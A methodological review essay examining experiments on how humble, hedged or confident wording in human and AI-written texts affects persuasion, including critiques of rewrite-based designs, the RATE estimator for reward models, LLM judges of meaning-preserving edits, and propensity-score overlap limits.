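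All six outcomes are opinions about a text or its author. Tierney and colleagues did not measure the evaluators' own views on gun control, climate change or immigration before and after reading, and they did not include a no-text control group. The experiment therefore measures perceived persuasiveness rather than attitude change.

Some evaluators will already have agreed with the argument they read. Random assignment keeps them from biasing the comparison between versions, but they can still make the average rating misleading. The humble versions may have lost points mainly among supporters, who wanted their opinion put forcefully, while opponents found the humble wording easier to accept. The average rating would then fall even though humility helped with the readers the writer most needed to persuade.

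The question about an undecided reader partly addresses this, and the drop on that question was only half as large. However, evaluators who answer it are guessing about somebody else. It would be better to ask evaluators for their own position first and then estimate the effect separately for supporters and opponents.

The results also come from single statements, and Tierney and colleagues point out that humility may work differently in a conversation, where each side responds to the other. It is unclear how much the effect varies by topic, because the results combine all three, and just over half of the final evaluations (3,285 of 6,195) concerned climate change.

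### Weaker claims in the humble version

To show how well the editing worked, Tierney and colleagues print the confident answer on gun control, quoted earlier, next to a humble edit of it. The edit does preserve the vivid phrase "weapons of murder". But other parts of the argument changed as well:

| Original | Humble edit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "needs to be passed immediately" | "should be passed soon" | The demand is weaker and less urgent |
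| "I know that guns are weapons of murder" | "I believe that guns can be weapons of murder" | The writer is less sure, and the claim no longer covers all guns |
| "need to be controlled" | "it would be better if they were controlled" | A necessity becomes a preference |
| "Guns do not protect people" | "I'm no expert, but I don't think that guns protect people" | The writer admits a lack of expertise and adds a personal hedge |

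The edit is also about half as long again, at 38 words against 25.

Some of these changes, such as hedges of likelihood, are hard to separate from humility. But humility doesn't require a later deadline. The editor could have written "I'm no expert, and I may be wrong, but I think gun control needs to be passed immediately", which admits the writer's limits and still demands just as much. Changing "immediately" to "soon" is therefore off-target, and so is changing a claim about guns in general to a claim about what guns can be.

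These changes could raise or lower the ratings. A weaker demand might be more persuasive because it is easier to agree with, or less persuasive because it may seem less worth making. The extra length probably helps the humble version, if anything, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from a model made readers more confident in its answers. If so, the effect of humility with length held fixed would be more negative than −0.16.

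One printed pair can't show how many of the nearly 1,500 edits changed the content, but Tierney and colleagues chose it as an example of an edit that changes only humility, so it is unlikely to be among the worst. The humble versions' lower informativeness ratings also suggest a wider problem, because ratings would fall if editors had made the claims vaguer, though readers may also feel less informed by a hesitant writer. Tierney and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could have people compare the strength of the claims in each pair and check whether persuasiveness falls when only the humility differs.

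### Three kinds of humility in one effect

The printed edit also shows only one of the three parts of intellectual humility. The writer admits limits and uncertainty but doesn't offer a counterpoint or express respect for people who disagree. Another editor might have added only "I understand why people want a gun at home". That version would also count as humble, but readers might respond to it quite differently.

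The −0.16 is therefore an average over whatever mix of devices the editors used, and the training probably influenced that mix. The phrase "I'm no expert, but" appears in the printed edit and in two of the humble statements that Tierney and colleagues used for training. If many editors used it, the −0.16 may reflect the effect of disclaiming expertise more than the effect of considering the other side.

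Evaluators rated three parts of humility separately, from 0 to 100: how well a text acknowledged uncertainty, respected the other side and acknowledged its author's limitations. They did not rate attention to counterpoints. Researchers could use these ratings to compare edits that mainly added respect with edits that mainly added doubt. The comparison would be suggestive at best, because editors chose which part to change, and those who added respect may have differed in skill or effort from those who added a disclaimer. To find the effect of each part, researchers would have to assign the parts to editors at random.

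Even careful coders struggle to agree on what counts as humble. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues divided humility and its opposite, intellectual arrogance, into many narrower labels. Three coders applied the labels to about 350 political Reddit posts. They worked through the first 50 together, and after each later round they discussed disagreements and revised the definitions where necessary. After the researchers removed the rarest labels, the coders' average agreement was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

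The editors in Tierney and colleagues' experiment had only a short lesson and a quiz, so their ideas of what they were adding or removing probably varied. Readers' ideas probably varied too, although the estimate rests on the assumption that they did not.

D'Alonzo and colleagues also treat humility as separate from tone, since people can make a serious or negative point in a humble way. On this view, the large drop in aggressiveness was another off-target change, and it might explain why the arguments became less persuasive. Tierney and colleagues include respect for other people's views in their definition of humility, so on their view making the text less aggressive was part of the editors' task. A writer who wants to sound humble without becoming less persuasive would need to know which view is right. If the arguments became less persuasive because they were less aggressive, the writer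 could admit uncertainty and still keep an angry tone.

### Humble and arrogant messages that differ in other ways

*Intellectual humility's effects on political polarization and engagement* (2025), by Natalie Jomini Stroud and Caroline Murray, reports an earlier experiment with a simpler design. It concerns affective polarization, which is hostility towards people on the other political side. Tierney and colleagues use it as their main example of the problem they set out to solve, which is that when some people read a humble political message and others an arrogant one, the messages differ in more than humility.

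Tierney and colleagues say this limits what the experiment can show about the effects of expressing humility. That is fair, but the design still gives a document effect, which is also causal.

The two experiments' findings need not conflict. D'Alonzo and colleagues cite Stroud and Murray's study among those that link humility with less political polarization. A humble message could make readers less hostile to the other side and still be less persuasive about gun control.

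The difference between the designs is also one of degree, because the edited versions of the gun-control argument differ in more than humility. Editing still seems clearly better for isolating a feature, since it keeps the topic, the position and most of the reasons the same, but how much better is unclear. When Tierney and colleagues compared statistical methods on their own texts, a simple difference between humble and non-humble texts sometimes agreed with the within-original estimate. That agreement doesn't show that editing made little difference, because the texts included the edits, which had already made the content of the two groups similar. A better check would compare only the 176 humble originals with the 167 non-humble ones. A gap in persuasiveness far from −0.16 would show how misleading separately written messages can be.

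## AI answers rewritten at three levels of confidence

Tierney and colleagues relied on human editors. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model respond to 240 claims and opinions at three levels of confidence. They told readers that the answers came from an AI system and measured how much each answer changed the readers' beliefs.

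Plain answers, with no hedges or confidence markers, persuaded readers most, followed by answers with confidence markers and then hedged answers. The evidence that confident answers are more persuasive than hedged ones is fairly good. The evidence that plain answers are more persuasive than both is weaker, because the model had rewritten the hedged and confident answers one more time than the plain ones.

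### From one plain answer to six versions

The researchers took 120 factual claims from a dataset built on real search questions with verified answers, and 120 opinions from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Tan and colleagues studied. They checked by hand that each opinion was inoffensive, made sense on its own and left room for disagreement.

The model then produced the answers in three steps:

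1. Given only the claim, it wrote a short answer with one citation and one key fact. Its default answers contained no words like "might" or "possibly", so the researchers treated them as medium confidence.
2. Given that answer and some extra factual material, it wrote a longer answer with more citations, facts and statistics, still in a plain tone.
3. Given each plain answer and a prompt containing typical hedges, it wrote a low-confidence version. A prompt containing typical confidence markers produced a high-confidence version. The rewrites were supposed to leave the content and the level of detail alone.

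The result is six versions of each answer:

| Detail | Confidence | Citations | Key facts | Statistics | Hedges | Confidence markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | Yes | No |
| Low | Medium | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | No | No |
| Low | High | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | No | Yes |
| High | Low | 2 or more | 2 or more | 2 or more | Yes | No |
| High | Medium | 2 or more | 2 or more | 2 or more | No | No |
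| High | High | 2 or more | 2 or more | 2 or more | No | Yes |

Each opinion needed twelve versions, six supporting it and six opposing it, which makes 2,160 texts in all.

One short answer in the paper concerns the host of the 2016 Summer Olympics. The low-confidence wording below is from the paper, and the other two are illustrations that follow the same rules:

| Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|
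| Low | "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil (Source: Encyclopedia Britannica, 2016)." |
| Medium | "It was Rio de Janeiro, Brazil (Source: Encyclopedia Britannica, 2016)." |
| High | "It was undoubtedly Rio de Janeiro, Brazil (Source: Encyclopedia Britannica, 2016)." |

(A caption in the paper labels the first of these as high confidence, apparently by mistake, since "might" is one of the paper's own examples of a hedge.)

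### Belief shift and belief switch

The participants were 304 adults in the United States, most with a university degree. About 94% had at least moderate trust in AI. Each participant read 24 answers in random order, 12 on factual claims and 12 on opinions. Each set of 12 included two answers from each of the six conditions. That gives 7,296 trials, or 2,432 at each level of confidence.

In each trial, participants first rated their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, which excluded 50 so that they had to take a side. They then read the AI's answer, reported which side they thought it took, and used the slider again with their first position marked on it. Finally, they rated how much the AI had influenced them. The AI was always right on factual claims, while on opinions it supported the participant's first position half the time and opposed it the other half.

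To score the answers, Wu and colleagues subtract 50 from each slider position, so that positive numbers mean agreement with the claim and negative numbers mean disagreement. Let xᵢ be the belief before reading and xₚ the belief afterwards. Let a be +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. The two measures are:

Belief switch = 1 if xᵢ × xₚ < 0, and 0 otherwise

Belief shift = a × (xₚ − xᵢ)

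Suppose the AI argues for closing Mill Street to cars, so a = +1. One reader moves from 30 to 45 on the slider, so xᵢ = −20 and xₚ = −5. The shift is +15, but the reader has not switched sides because both numbers are negative. Another reader moves from 45 to 55, so xᵢ = −5 and xₚ = +5. The shift is only +10, but this reader has switched sides. If the AI argues against the closure, a = −1, and a reader who moves from 80 to 60 has a shift of −1 × (10 − 30) = +20.

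Shift measures how far readers move towards the AI's position, and switch records whether they cross the midpoint. The switch formula leaves out the AI's position (a), so it also counts readers who move from the AI's side to the opposite side. This probably makes little difference, because readers who thought the AI agreed with them very rarely switched.

Both are measures of attitude change, but no group answered twice without reading anything in between, so some of the change may come from being asked again. That would affect all three levels equally, so it would not change the differences between them.

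Showing every participant all the conditions makes the comparison more precise, because people who change their minds easily count equally towards each level of confidence. But someone who reads "I'm not sure" a minute after "undoubtedly" may notice the tone more than someone who reads a single answer.

### Plain answers moved readers most

| Outcome | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
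|---|---|---|---|
| Mean belief shift, in points | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Trials with movement against the AI | 553 (22.7%) | 429 (17.6%) | 425 (17.5%) |
| Influence readers thought the AI had, from 0 to 100 | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |

The regression, which adjusts for such things as the strength of the reader's first opinion, puts the medium answers 5.84 points above the hedged ones and the high-confidence answers 3.42 points above them. Each figure has a standard error of 1.16, so neither difference is likely to be chance. (Strictly, these two figures are for the short answers, because the regression lets the effect of confidence vary with detail.)

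The paper does not report a direct test of the difference between medium and high confidence, which is what makes the effect non-linear. A rough test can be made from the two estimates, which differ by 2.42 points. Each condition had the same number of trials, so the standard error of this difference should also be about 1.16. The difference is therefore about two standard errors (p ≈ 0.04), which is some, but not strong, evidence that it is real.

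Medium confidence also more than doubled the odds of a belief switch compared with low confidence, while high confidence had no significant effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that highly confident answers were no more persuasive than hedged ones. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant result on one measure doesn't rule out an effect, and highly confident answers clearly did better on the other measure.

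None of these effects is large. The standard errors imply that shifts had a standard deviation of around 30 points across trials, so the five-point gap between hedged and plain answers is about 0.17 standard deviations. That is close to the typical effect of a message variation in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review.

Detail mattered about as much as tone. Lengthening answers with extra facts more than doubled the odds of a switch and added 3.72 points to the shift. The paper reports a mean shift of 11.6 for both short and detailed answers, which can't be right because the average over all trials was about 13.1. If 11.6 is the figure for short answers, detailed ones must have averaged about 14.7. The interaction between detail and confidence was not significant, so the experiment gives no clear sign that facts make up for hedges, as the sales figures did in the invented Mill Street example.

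Readers moved further on factual claims (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9). They also moved further when their initial opinion was weak, and the differences between confidence levels were much larger among these readers. The regression doesn't estimate the effect of confidence separately for facts and opinions, so anyone interested in political persuasion can't tell from the averages whether plain wording has the same advantage when there is no correct answer.

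### Readers who moved away from the AI

Readers moved away from the AI's answer in 1,407 trials (19.3%). This happened more often after hedged answers than after plain or confident ones.

The paper's text gives a rate of 45.1% for high confidence, but its table lists 425 cases, which is 17.5% of 2,432. The accompanying regression result also looks wrong. It has the same coefficient and standard error as the result for belief switches, and its positive sign would mean that medium confidence made movement against the AI more common, when the counts show the opposite. The counts are better evidence because they add up to the total and match the printed percentages for the other two levels.

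Some of these readers had misread the answer. In 712 trials, participants misidentified the AI's side, and in 75% of those they moved against its actual position, compared with 13% of the other trials. More than a third of all movements against the AI involved such a misreading. Some of these participants may have been persuaded by what they thought the answer said.

However, misreading doesn't explain why hedged answers did worse. Participants misread 246 low-confidence answers, 218 medium-confidence ones and 248 high-confidence ones, yet they moved against the AI 128 more times at the low level than at the high level.

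Confident answers moved readers less on average than plain ones, probably because readers moved towards the AI less often, or less far. Many readers don't seem to have pushed back out of resentment at a machine that sounded too sure of itself, since 425 moved against the AI after confident answers and 429 after plain ones.

### An extra rewrite for the hedged and confident answers

The model wrote each short plain answer once, then rewrote it to make the hedged and confident versions. For the detailed answers, the hedged and confident versions also took one more pass than the plain version, three instead of two. Rewriting can make a text longer, more awkward or more repetitive, regardless of the requested tone.

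This is a particular problem for the non-linear result, because any harm from the extra rewrite would affect only the low and high levels. If the extra rewrite lowered the average shift by 3 points, the averages without that effect would be 13.6 for low confidence, 15.6 for medium and 16.2 for high. Persuasion would then rise with confidence, with no dip at the high level. If rewriting improves the text instead, the real advantage of plain answers is larger than the measured one.

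The comparison between hedged and confident answers is safer, since the model rewrote both the same number of times. The confident answers were ahead by 2.6 points on the raw averages and by 3.42 in the regression (p = 0.003). The researchers could have made the plain answers comparable too by having the model rewrite every version, a method the next section explains.

In an additional experiment on AI explanations, Steyvers and colleagues similarly gave the model its original explanation and asked it to rewrite the text as if it were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. All three versions were rewrites of the same text, so a general effect of rewriting could not favour the middle one.

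### Hedges that take back the answer

The low-confidence prompts drew on phrases such as "I'm not sure", "It is not clear" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". "I'm not sure, but it was Rio de Janeiro" still gives the reader an answer, while "I cannot provide a definitive answer" at least partly withdraws it. A reader who changes their view less after the second phrase may be responding to the missing answer rather than the tone.

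Instructing a model to sound unsure may change its reasoning as well as its wording. Steyvers and colleagues give an example from a physics question in which two carts collide and stick together, so that both have the same velocity afterwards. The explanation written to sound sure correctly used this fact, but the one written to sound unsure included the objection that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which makes no sense if they are stuck together.

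Checking the features that Wu and colleagues specified would not reveal this kind of off-target change, because a rewrite can keep one citation, one fact and one statistic while drawing a weaker conclusion from them. When asked which side the AI took, participants misread hedged answers about as often as confident ones. Most hedged answers must therefore still have taken a recognisable side, but they may have argued for it less well.

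The experiment also had no manipulation check for confidence. Participants reported which side the AI was on and how much it had influenced them, but not how confident it sounded. The labels "low", "medium" and "high" therefore describe only the wording of the texts.

This leaves open the possibility that the effect was non-linear only because readers heard the plain answers as the most confident. Persuasion may then have risen steadily with perceived confidence. People rarely announce their confidence in things they know. "It was Rio de Janeiro", followed by a source, may sound surer than "I can confidently say that it was Rio de Janeiro", which hints that someone might doubt it. Asking readers to rate how confident each answer sounded would have tested this.

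### Correct answers and excluded participants

Wu and colleagues made sure every factual answer was correct, so that accuracy would not interfere with the effect of wording. Hedging these answers made them less persuasive, which was bad for readers. But real models are sometimes wrong, and hedging a wrong answer could protect readers. A later section covers experiments that test this directly.

The researchers recruited 320 people and excluded six who failed an attention check and ten who scored below 50% on the factual claims. The second exclusion is awkward because the AI was always right, so a reader's final accuracy was just the share of claims on which they ended up agreeing with it. If the rule used final answers, as seems likely, it selected participants on the outcome by removing some of the people the AI had failed to persuade.

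Excluding these ten people probably did little damage, because there were so few of them and each participant saw every condition. They would have added 80 trials at each level of confidence to the 2,432 in the analysis. They would have had to shift about 73 points further, on average, after confident answers than after plain ones to cancel the plain answers' 2.4-point lead. The exclusion may make the AI look slightly more persuasive overall, but it can't plausibly explain the differences between the levels.

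The regression adjusts for whether participants thought the AI agreed with them, which they reported after reading its answer. If tone affects that judgement, the adjustment could remove part of the effect of tone or distort it. The raw averages don't have this problem, and they put the three confidence levels in the same order as the regression does.

### Two switches instead of one dial

The "medium confidence" answers contained no expression of confidence, not even a mild one such as "I'm fairly sure". A developer who reads that moderate confidence persuades best, and tells a model to sound moderately confident, may get mild hedges that this experiment did not test.

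In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the middle level did mean "I am somewhat sure", and the result was different. About 180 participants in three experiments estimated the chance that an AI's answer was right. Their estimates rose from "not sure" to "somewhat sure", and again to "sure".

The two findings are compatible. "Somewhat sure" is a hedge, so a steady rise from strong hedge to mild hedge to confidence marker doesn't show where an answer with neither a hedge nor a confidence marker would fall. The outcomes also differ, since one is whether people judge an AI to be right about a physics question and the other is whether they change their own opinion. Many participants knew little about the subjects and had little to judge by except the AI's wording.

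An earlier experiment by Xu, Song and Lee agrees better with the non-linear result. They gave 156 people simulated AI help in Codenames, a word-guessing game, and each person saw only one level of uncertainty. Plain text was again the medium level, and it led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than either high or low uncertainty, whether or not the AI's advice was accurate. The two experiments are not fully independent, because Wu and colleagues based their hedges and confidence markers on this study. If those phrases sound unnatural, both experiments would favour plain text for that reason.

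The results are clearer if we treat hedges and confidence markers as two separate additions to a plain answer. Compared with plain answers, adding hedges lowered the average shift by 5.0 points and adding confidence markers lowered it by 2.4. On this reading, there is no ideal amount of confidence to aim for.

*Style over Substance* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of 504 research papers, tested combinations of hedges and confidence markers, which a comparison of three versions leaves out. Adding hedges to confident rewrites lowered the scores from all three reviewer models. Removing the confidence markers from confident rewrites, while keeping hedges rare, significantly lowered the scores from only one model. Adding confidence markers to heavily hedged rewrites lowered the scores further, perhaps because the mixture seemed inconsistent.

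Those judges were models, so the scores are weak evidence about human readers, but the design would work equally well with people. For Mill Street, it would need four versions: "Shops will gain", "Shops might gain", "Shops will undoubtedly gain", and a mixed version such as "I'm no planner, but shops will undoubtedly gain". The mixed version should ideally use the same hedge as the hedged one, but "might undoubtedly" is not natural English, and "I'm not sure, but" has the same problem. The researcher would therefore need a longer text, with the hedge and "undoubtedly" on different claims, and would have to keep each on the same claim in every version where it appears.

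## Rewriting a text twice to cancel the side effects of rewriting

In the experiment with three levels of confidence, the model rewrote the hedged and confident answers one more time than the plain ones, so part of the measured effect may come from rewriting itself. RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, addresses this by rewriting each text to the opposite tone, rewriting it back, and comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

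Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *RATE* to find out what reward models respond to. A reward model is a program that scores texts as a stand-in for human approval, and developers use the scores to train language models. Their tests therefore measure a machine's scores rather than people's opinions, but most of the reasoning also applies to human readers.

### Corrected typos and a missing "perhaps"

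Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to change one attribute of a text and "nothing else", but it often changed more. One film review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". Asked to change whether the review started with a vowel, GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the typos, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But the score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, which showed that the increase came from correcting the typos.

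Newer models have the same problem. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The loss of pronouns matters for research on hedging because hedges such as "I think" and "it seems to me" contain pronouns.

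In one edit that was supposed to correct only grammar, a model dropped the "perhaps" from "perhaps America is not ready". It also reversed the writer's reason, that the perks do not outweigh the cons, to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The models also had an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes, but it's hard to see how it could have prompted the reversal.

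### Comparing one rewrite with another

As before, let T be the tone, with T = 1 for humble and T = 0 for confident. The rest of the text now needs two symbols. Z is what rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and Q is what rewriting may change, such as spelling. Let S₀ be the original's score, S₁ the score after the first rewrite, which reverses the tone, and S₂ the score after the second, which restores it. For each text, RATE subtracts the confident rewrite's score from the humble rewrite's score:

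Confident original: S₁ − S₂

Humble original: S₂ − S₁

The average of these differences over all the texts is the estimated feature effect.

This works under two assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction, so Q is the same on average after a rewrite towards humility as after one towards confidence. Second, Q's effect on the score does not depend on the tone or the other content, so S = f(T, Z) + g(Q).

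Let ḡ be the average of g(Q) after a rewrite. For a confident original, comparing the first rewrite with the original gives, on average:

S₁ − S₀ = [f(1, Z) − f(0, Z)] + [ḡ − g(Q)]

The first bracket is the effect of tone and the second is the side effect of rewriting. Comparing the two rewrites removes the second bracket:

S₁ − S₂ = [f(1, Z) + ḡ] − [f(0, Z) + ḡ] = f(1, Z) − f(0, Z)

Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimate is right on average and gets closer to the true effect as the number of texts grows. Individual rewrites can have different errors, as long as the average error is the same in both directions.

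Suppose humble wording lowers support for closing Mill Street by 4 points. One writer's confident argument is full of typos, which cost it 3 points. Another writer's humble argument has no typos and includes sales figures. With invented numbers, average support after reading each version might be:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument with typos | 54 (confident) | 53 (humble) | 57 (confident) |
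| Argument with sales figures | 56 (humble) | 60 (confident) | 56 (humble) |

The naive method compares the two originals and gives 56 − 54 = +2, which has the wrong sign. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 53 − 54 = −1 for one argument and 56 − 60 = −4 for the other, an average of −2.5. RATE gives 53 − 57 = −4 and 56 − 60 = −4, so it recovers the true effect.

Rewriting in both directions did not cancel the error in the single-rewrite estimate, because only the confident argument had typos to correct. Tierney and colleagues edited in both directions, which protects against a side effect that is the same for humble and confident originals. RATE also works when one group of originals needs more correction than the other.

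### Tests on reward models

To test RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews, but only to those that started with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score and the first letter should not affect it, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be about zero. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.

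In a second test, they examined whether a review's length affects the output of a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Length should make little difference. They selected about 9,000 reviews, varying the share of positive reviews that were long from half to all. The naive estimate changed greatly with this share, the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

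A third test, with 5,148 chatbot answers, measured how much helpfulness affects a reward model's score. Nobody knows the true effect, but it should not change when researchers select answers so that helpfulness and complexity are correlated. The naive estimate did change, while the estimates from both rewriting methods were fairly stable, and RATE's was the more stable of the two.

The correction also matters for reward models in actual use. The naive method estimated much larger effects of length than RATE did, so the higher scores these models give long answers may come mainly from other differences between long and short answers.

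These are good tests of the arithmetic but weaker evidence about tone. GPT-4o corrects typos almost every time, whichever way it is changing the text, so the typo test nearly guarantees that the first assumption holds. None of the tests changed how confident a text sounded.

### From scores to readers

To use RATE with people, a researcher would randomly show each reader either the humble or the confident rewrite and measure the reader's attitude. The equations stay the same, with average attitudes in place of scores. A reward model can score each version of a text independently, but a person who has read one version of an argument will read the next differently. Each reader should therefore see only one version, which means recruiting many more readers. The rewriting is cheap, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

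Showing some readers the originals also helps. The second rewrite has the same tone as the original, so if readers respond to the two differently, the difference would be a side effect of rewriting.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people pairs of texts made with RATE that differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Reward scores are therefore a poor substitute for human responses, even when the rewriting method is sound. The study doesn't show what changes people's minds, because participants chose which of two responses they preferred.

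### Why hedging can break the assumptions

A model corrects typos in the same way whether it is adding hedges or removing them, but other side effects depend on the direction. Hedges add words, so the humble rewrite will usually be longer, whichever version came first. A model that removes "might" may also strengthen the rest of the claim, for example by writing that shops will "gain a great deal".

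Let b₁ be the average side effect of a rewrite towards humility and b₀ the average side effect of a rewrite towards confidence. RATE then estimates:

True effect + (b₁ − b₀)

Suppose the extra words in the humble version raise support for the closure by 1 point, and the stronger claim in the confident version raises it by 2. The true effect of −4 would then be measured as −4 + 1 − 2 = −5. As in Tierney and colleagues' experiment, starting from both humble and confident originals does not remove this kind of error.

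Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) give good reason to expect such an imbalance. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, they asked five models to paraphrase or restyle sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, without asking for a change of tone. Depending on the model and the task, up to 75% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. This tendency reinforces a rewrite towards confidence and works against one towards humility.

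*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared adding and removing a range of features. A language model rated the rewrites from 1 to 10, with high scores for making the intended change and little else. Rewrites that added a feature averaged 9.38, and those that removed one averaged 7.97. The researchers added features to low-scoring answers and removed them from high-scoring ones, so differences between the answers may explain part of the gap.

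The gap almost disappeared, at 9.60 against 9.32, when He and colleagues screened out unsuitable features and gave the rewriting model the exact words to edit. A hedging experiment could likewise tell the model to change "will" to "might" in one sentence and leave every other sentence as it is. A script can then check that nothing else has changed, which may make a second rewrite unnecessary.

A placebo edit can control for length. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) applies this idea to texts that language models use to answer questions, comparing the effect of hiding the correct answer with the effect of hiding something else of the same size. For Mill Street, one version could begin "I'm no planner, but" and another "As for Mill Street,", which is also four words long but contains no admission.

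RATE also assumes that a second pass through the model changes Q no more than the first does. This seems roughly true of the scientific sentences in the experiment by Belem and colleagues, where most changes in certainty came with the first paraphrase. It was not true of the medical sentences, as Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A researcher could equalise the number of passes by putting the first rewrite through the model again with an instruction to keep its tone, though this may change the text less than an instruction to reverse the tone.

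The second assumption can fail too. For example, readers might forgive typos in a humble argument but not in a confident one. Humble wording might then lower support by 1 point in a text with typos and by 4 points in a clean one. RATE would estimate an effect of −4 points, because both rewrites are clean. That estimate would be wrong for the original texts but probably right for AI-written text, which rarely contains typos.

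### Checking what else changed

RATE cannot remove side effects that depend on direction, so researchers still need to check the rewrites before readers see them. Using another language model for this is convenient but risky. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one change to each of 80 passages, such as replacing "often" with "always" or "roughly" with "exactly". Four models then judged whether each altered passage kept its meaning and could serve as a style-only rewrite, and the correct answer was always no.

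The table shows how many altered passages each model wrongly approved, out of its usable judgements:

| Judge | Planted change only | Other sentences reworded too | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

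Rewording the surrounding sentences made the planted change much easier to miss or excuse. DeepSeek approved one passage while describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The checklist prevented most of the false approvals. It covered factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and causal claims.

The checklist may also make judges too strict. Kaliutau did not test it on full paraphrases that kept the meaning. A review of 24 of the reworded passages found a possible further change in 20, so the judges may sometimes have rejected a passage for a fault other than the planted one.

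The checklist needs an exception for a hedging experiment, because the researcher wants the certainty to change. The judge should have a list of the planned hedges and reject any other change. If the plan is to turn "shops will gain" into "shops might gain", the judge should reject "most shops might gain".

Simple automatic checks have similar problems. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) requires rewrites to keep every number and the same count of negations, and to add no web links. For hedging, it also requires a word overlap of at least 0.70 and a length between 0.95 and 1.40 times the original. A hedged version can therefore be 40% longer and still pass, which is too lenient for an experiment meant to hold length fixed. The negation rule could also reject a good hedge such as "I'm not sure". No rule of this kind would detect "soon" replacing "immediately", the change that weakened the demand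 in the gun-control argument.

People should therefore check at least a sample. In *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a study of rewritten student summaries, each evaluator saw 50 summaries, each with two rewrites in random order, without being told which method had produced each rewrite. They rated each rewrite separately on a three-point scale before comparing the two directly. A hedging experiment could use a similar procedure, with evaluators rating whether each version makes the same demand and gives the same reasons as the original. The evaluators should not be the people whose attitudes the experiment measures, because comparing the versions shows them what the researchers changed.

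## Statistical correction for other differences between texts

Even after double rewriting and careful checking, humble and confident versions will differ in some unintended ways. Researchers can try to correct for these differences statistically by comparing humble texts only with confident texts whose other content is similar. This works well when they know what else differs and can measure it. It is much harder when they rely on a language model to find the other differences, because the model usually detects the tone as well.

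### Propensity scores and overlap

A text's propensity score is the probability that a text with its other content is humble:

e(Z) = Pr(T = 1 | Z)

Suppose researchers collect 200 arguments for closing Mill Street, half of them with sales figures. Average support after reading is the same as in the earlier example:

| | Humble texts | Confident texts | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales figures | 80 texts, average 56 | 20 texts, average 57 | 0.8 |
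| No sales figures | 20 texts, average 50 | 80 texts, average 54 | 0.2 |

The raw averages are 54.8 for humble texts and 54.6 for confident ones, so humble wording seems to raise support by 0.2 points. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this estimate by giving each humble text a weight of 1/e(Z) and each confident text a weight of 1/(1 − e(Z)). The 20 humble texts without figures now count five times each, and the 80 with figures count 1.25 times each, so each of these two groups counts as 100 texts. The weighted averages are 53 for humble texts and 55.5 for confident ones. The difference of −2.5 points is the true feature effect for this mix of texts.

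The correction requires overlap, meaning that every kind of content occurs in both humble and confident texts, so that e(Z) is never 0 or 1. If only one of the 100 texts with figures were confident, that text would have a weight of 100 and could largely determine the result. If none were confident, the data would not show how readers respond to a confident text with figures.

If every humble version in a minimal-pair experiment is longer than every confident one, statistical correction can separate the effect of tone from the effect of length only if the researcher assumes how length affects readers. It is better to write some long confident versions and some short humble ones before the experiment starts.

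### Why a better summary of the text can make things worse

Sales figures are easy to count, but texts also differ in ways that nobody has listed. Researchers often use a language model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and adjust for those numbers. A crude embedding misses differences that affect readers, but one rich enough to capture everything also captures the hedges. The embedding then perfectly predicts which texts are humble, so every propensity score is 0 or 1 and no humble text has a comparable confident one.

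Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve when guessing a text's tone from its representation. For any α between 0 and 0.5:

Share of texts with propensity scores from α to 1 − α ≤ R/α

This holds because even the best guess about a text with a score between 0.1 and 0.9 has at least a 10% chance of being wrong. If a classifier guesses the tone wrong for 2% of texts, at most 0.02/0.1 = 20% of texts can have scores in that range. The rest, at least 80%, have very few counterparts with the opposite tone.

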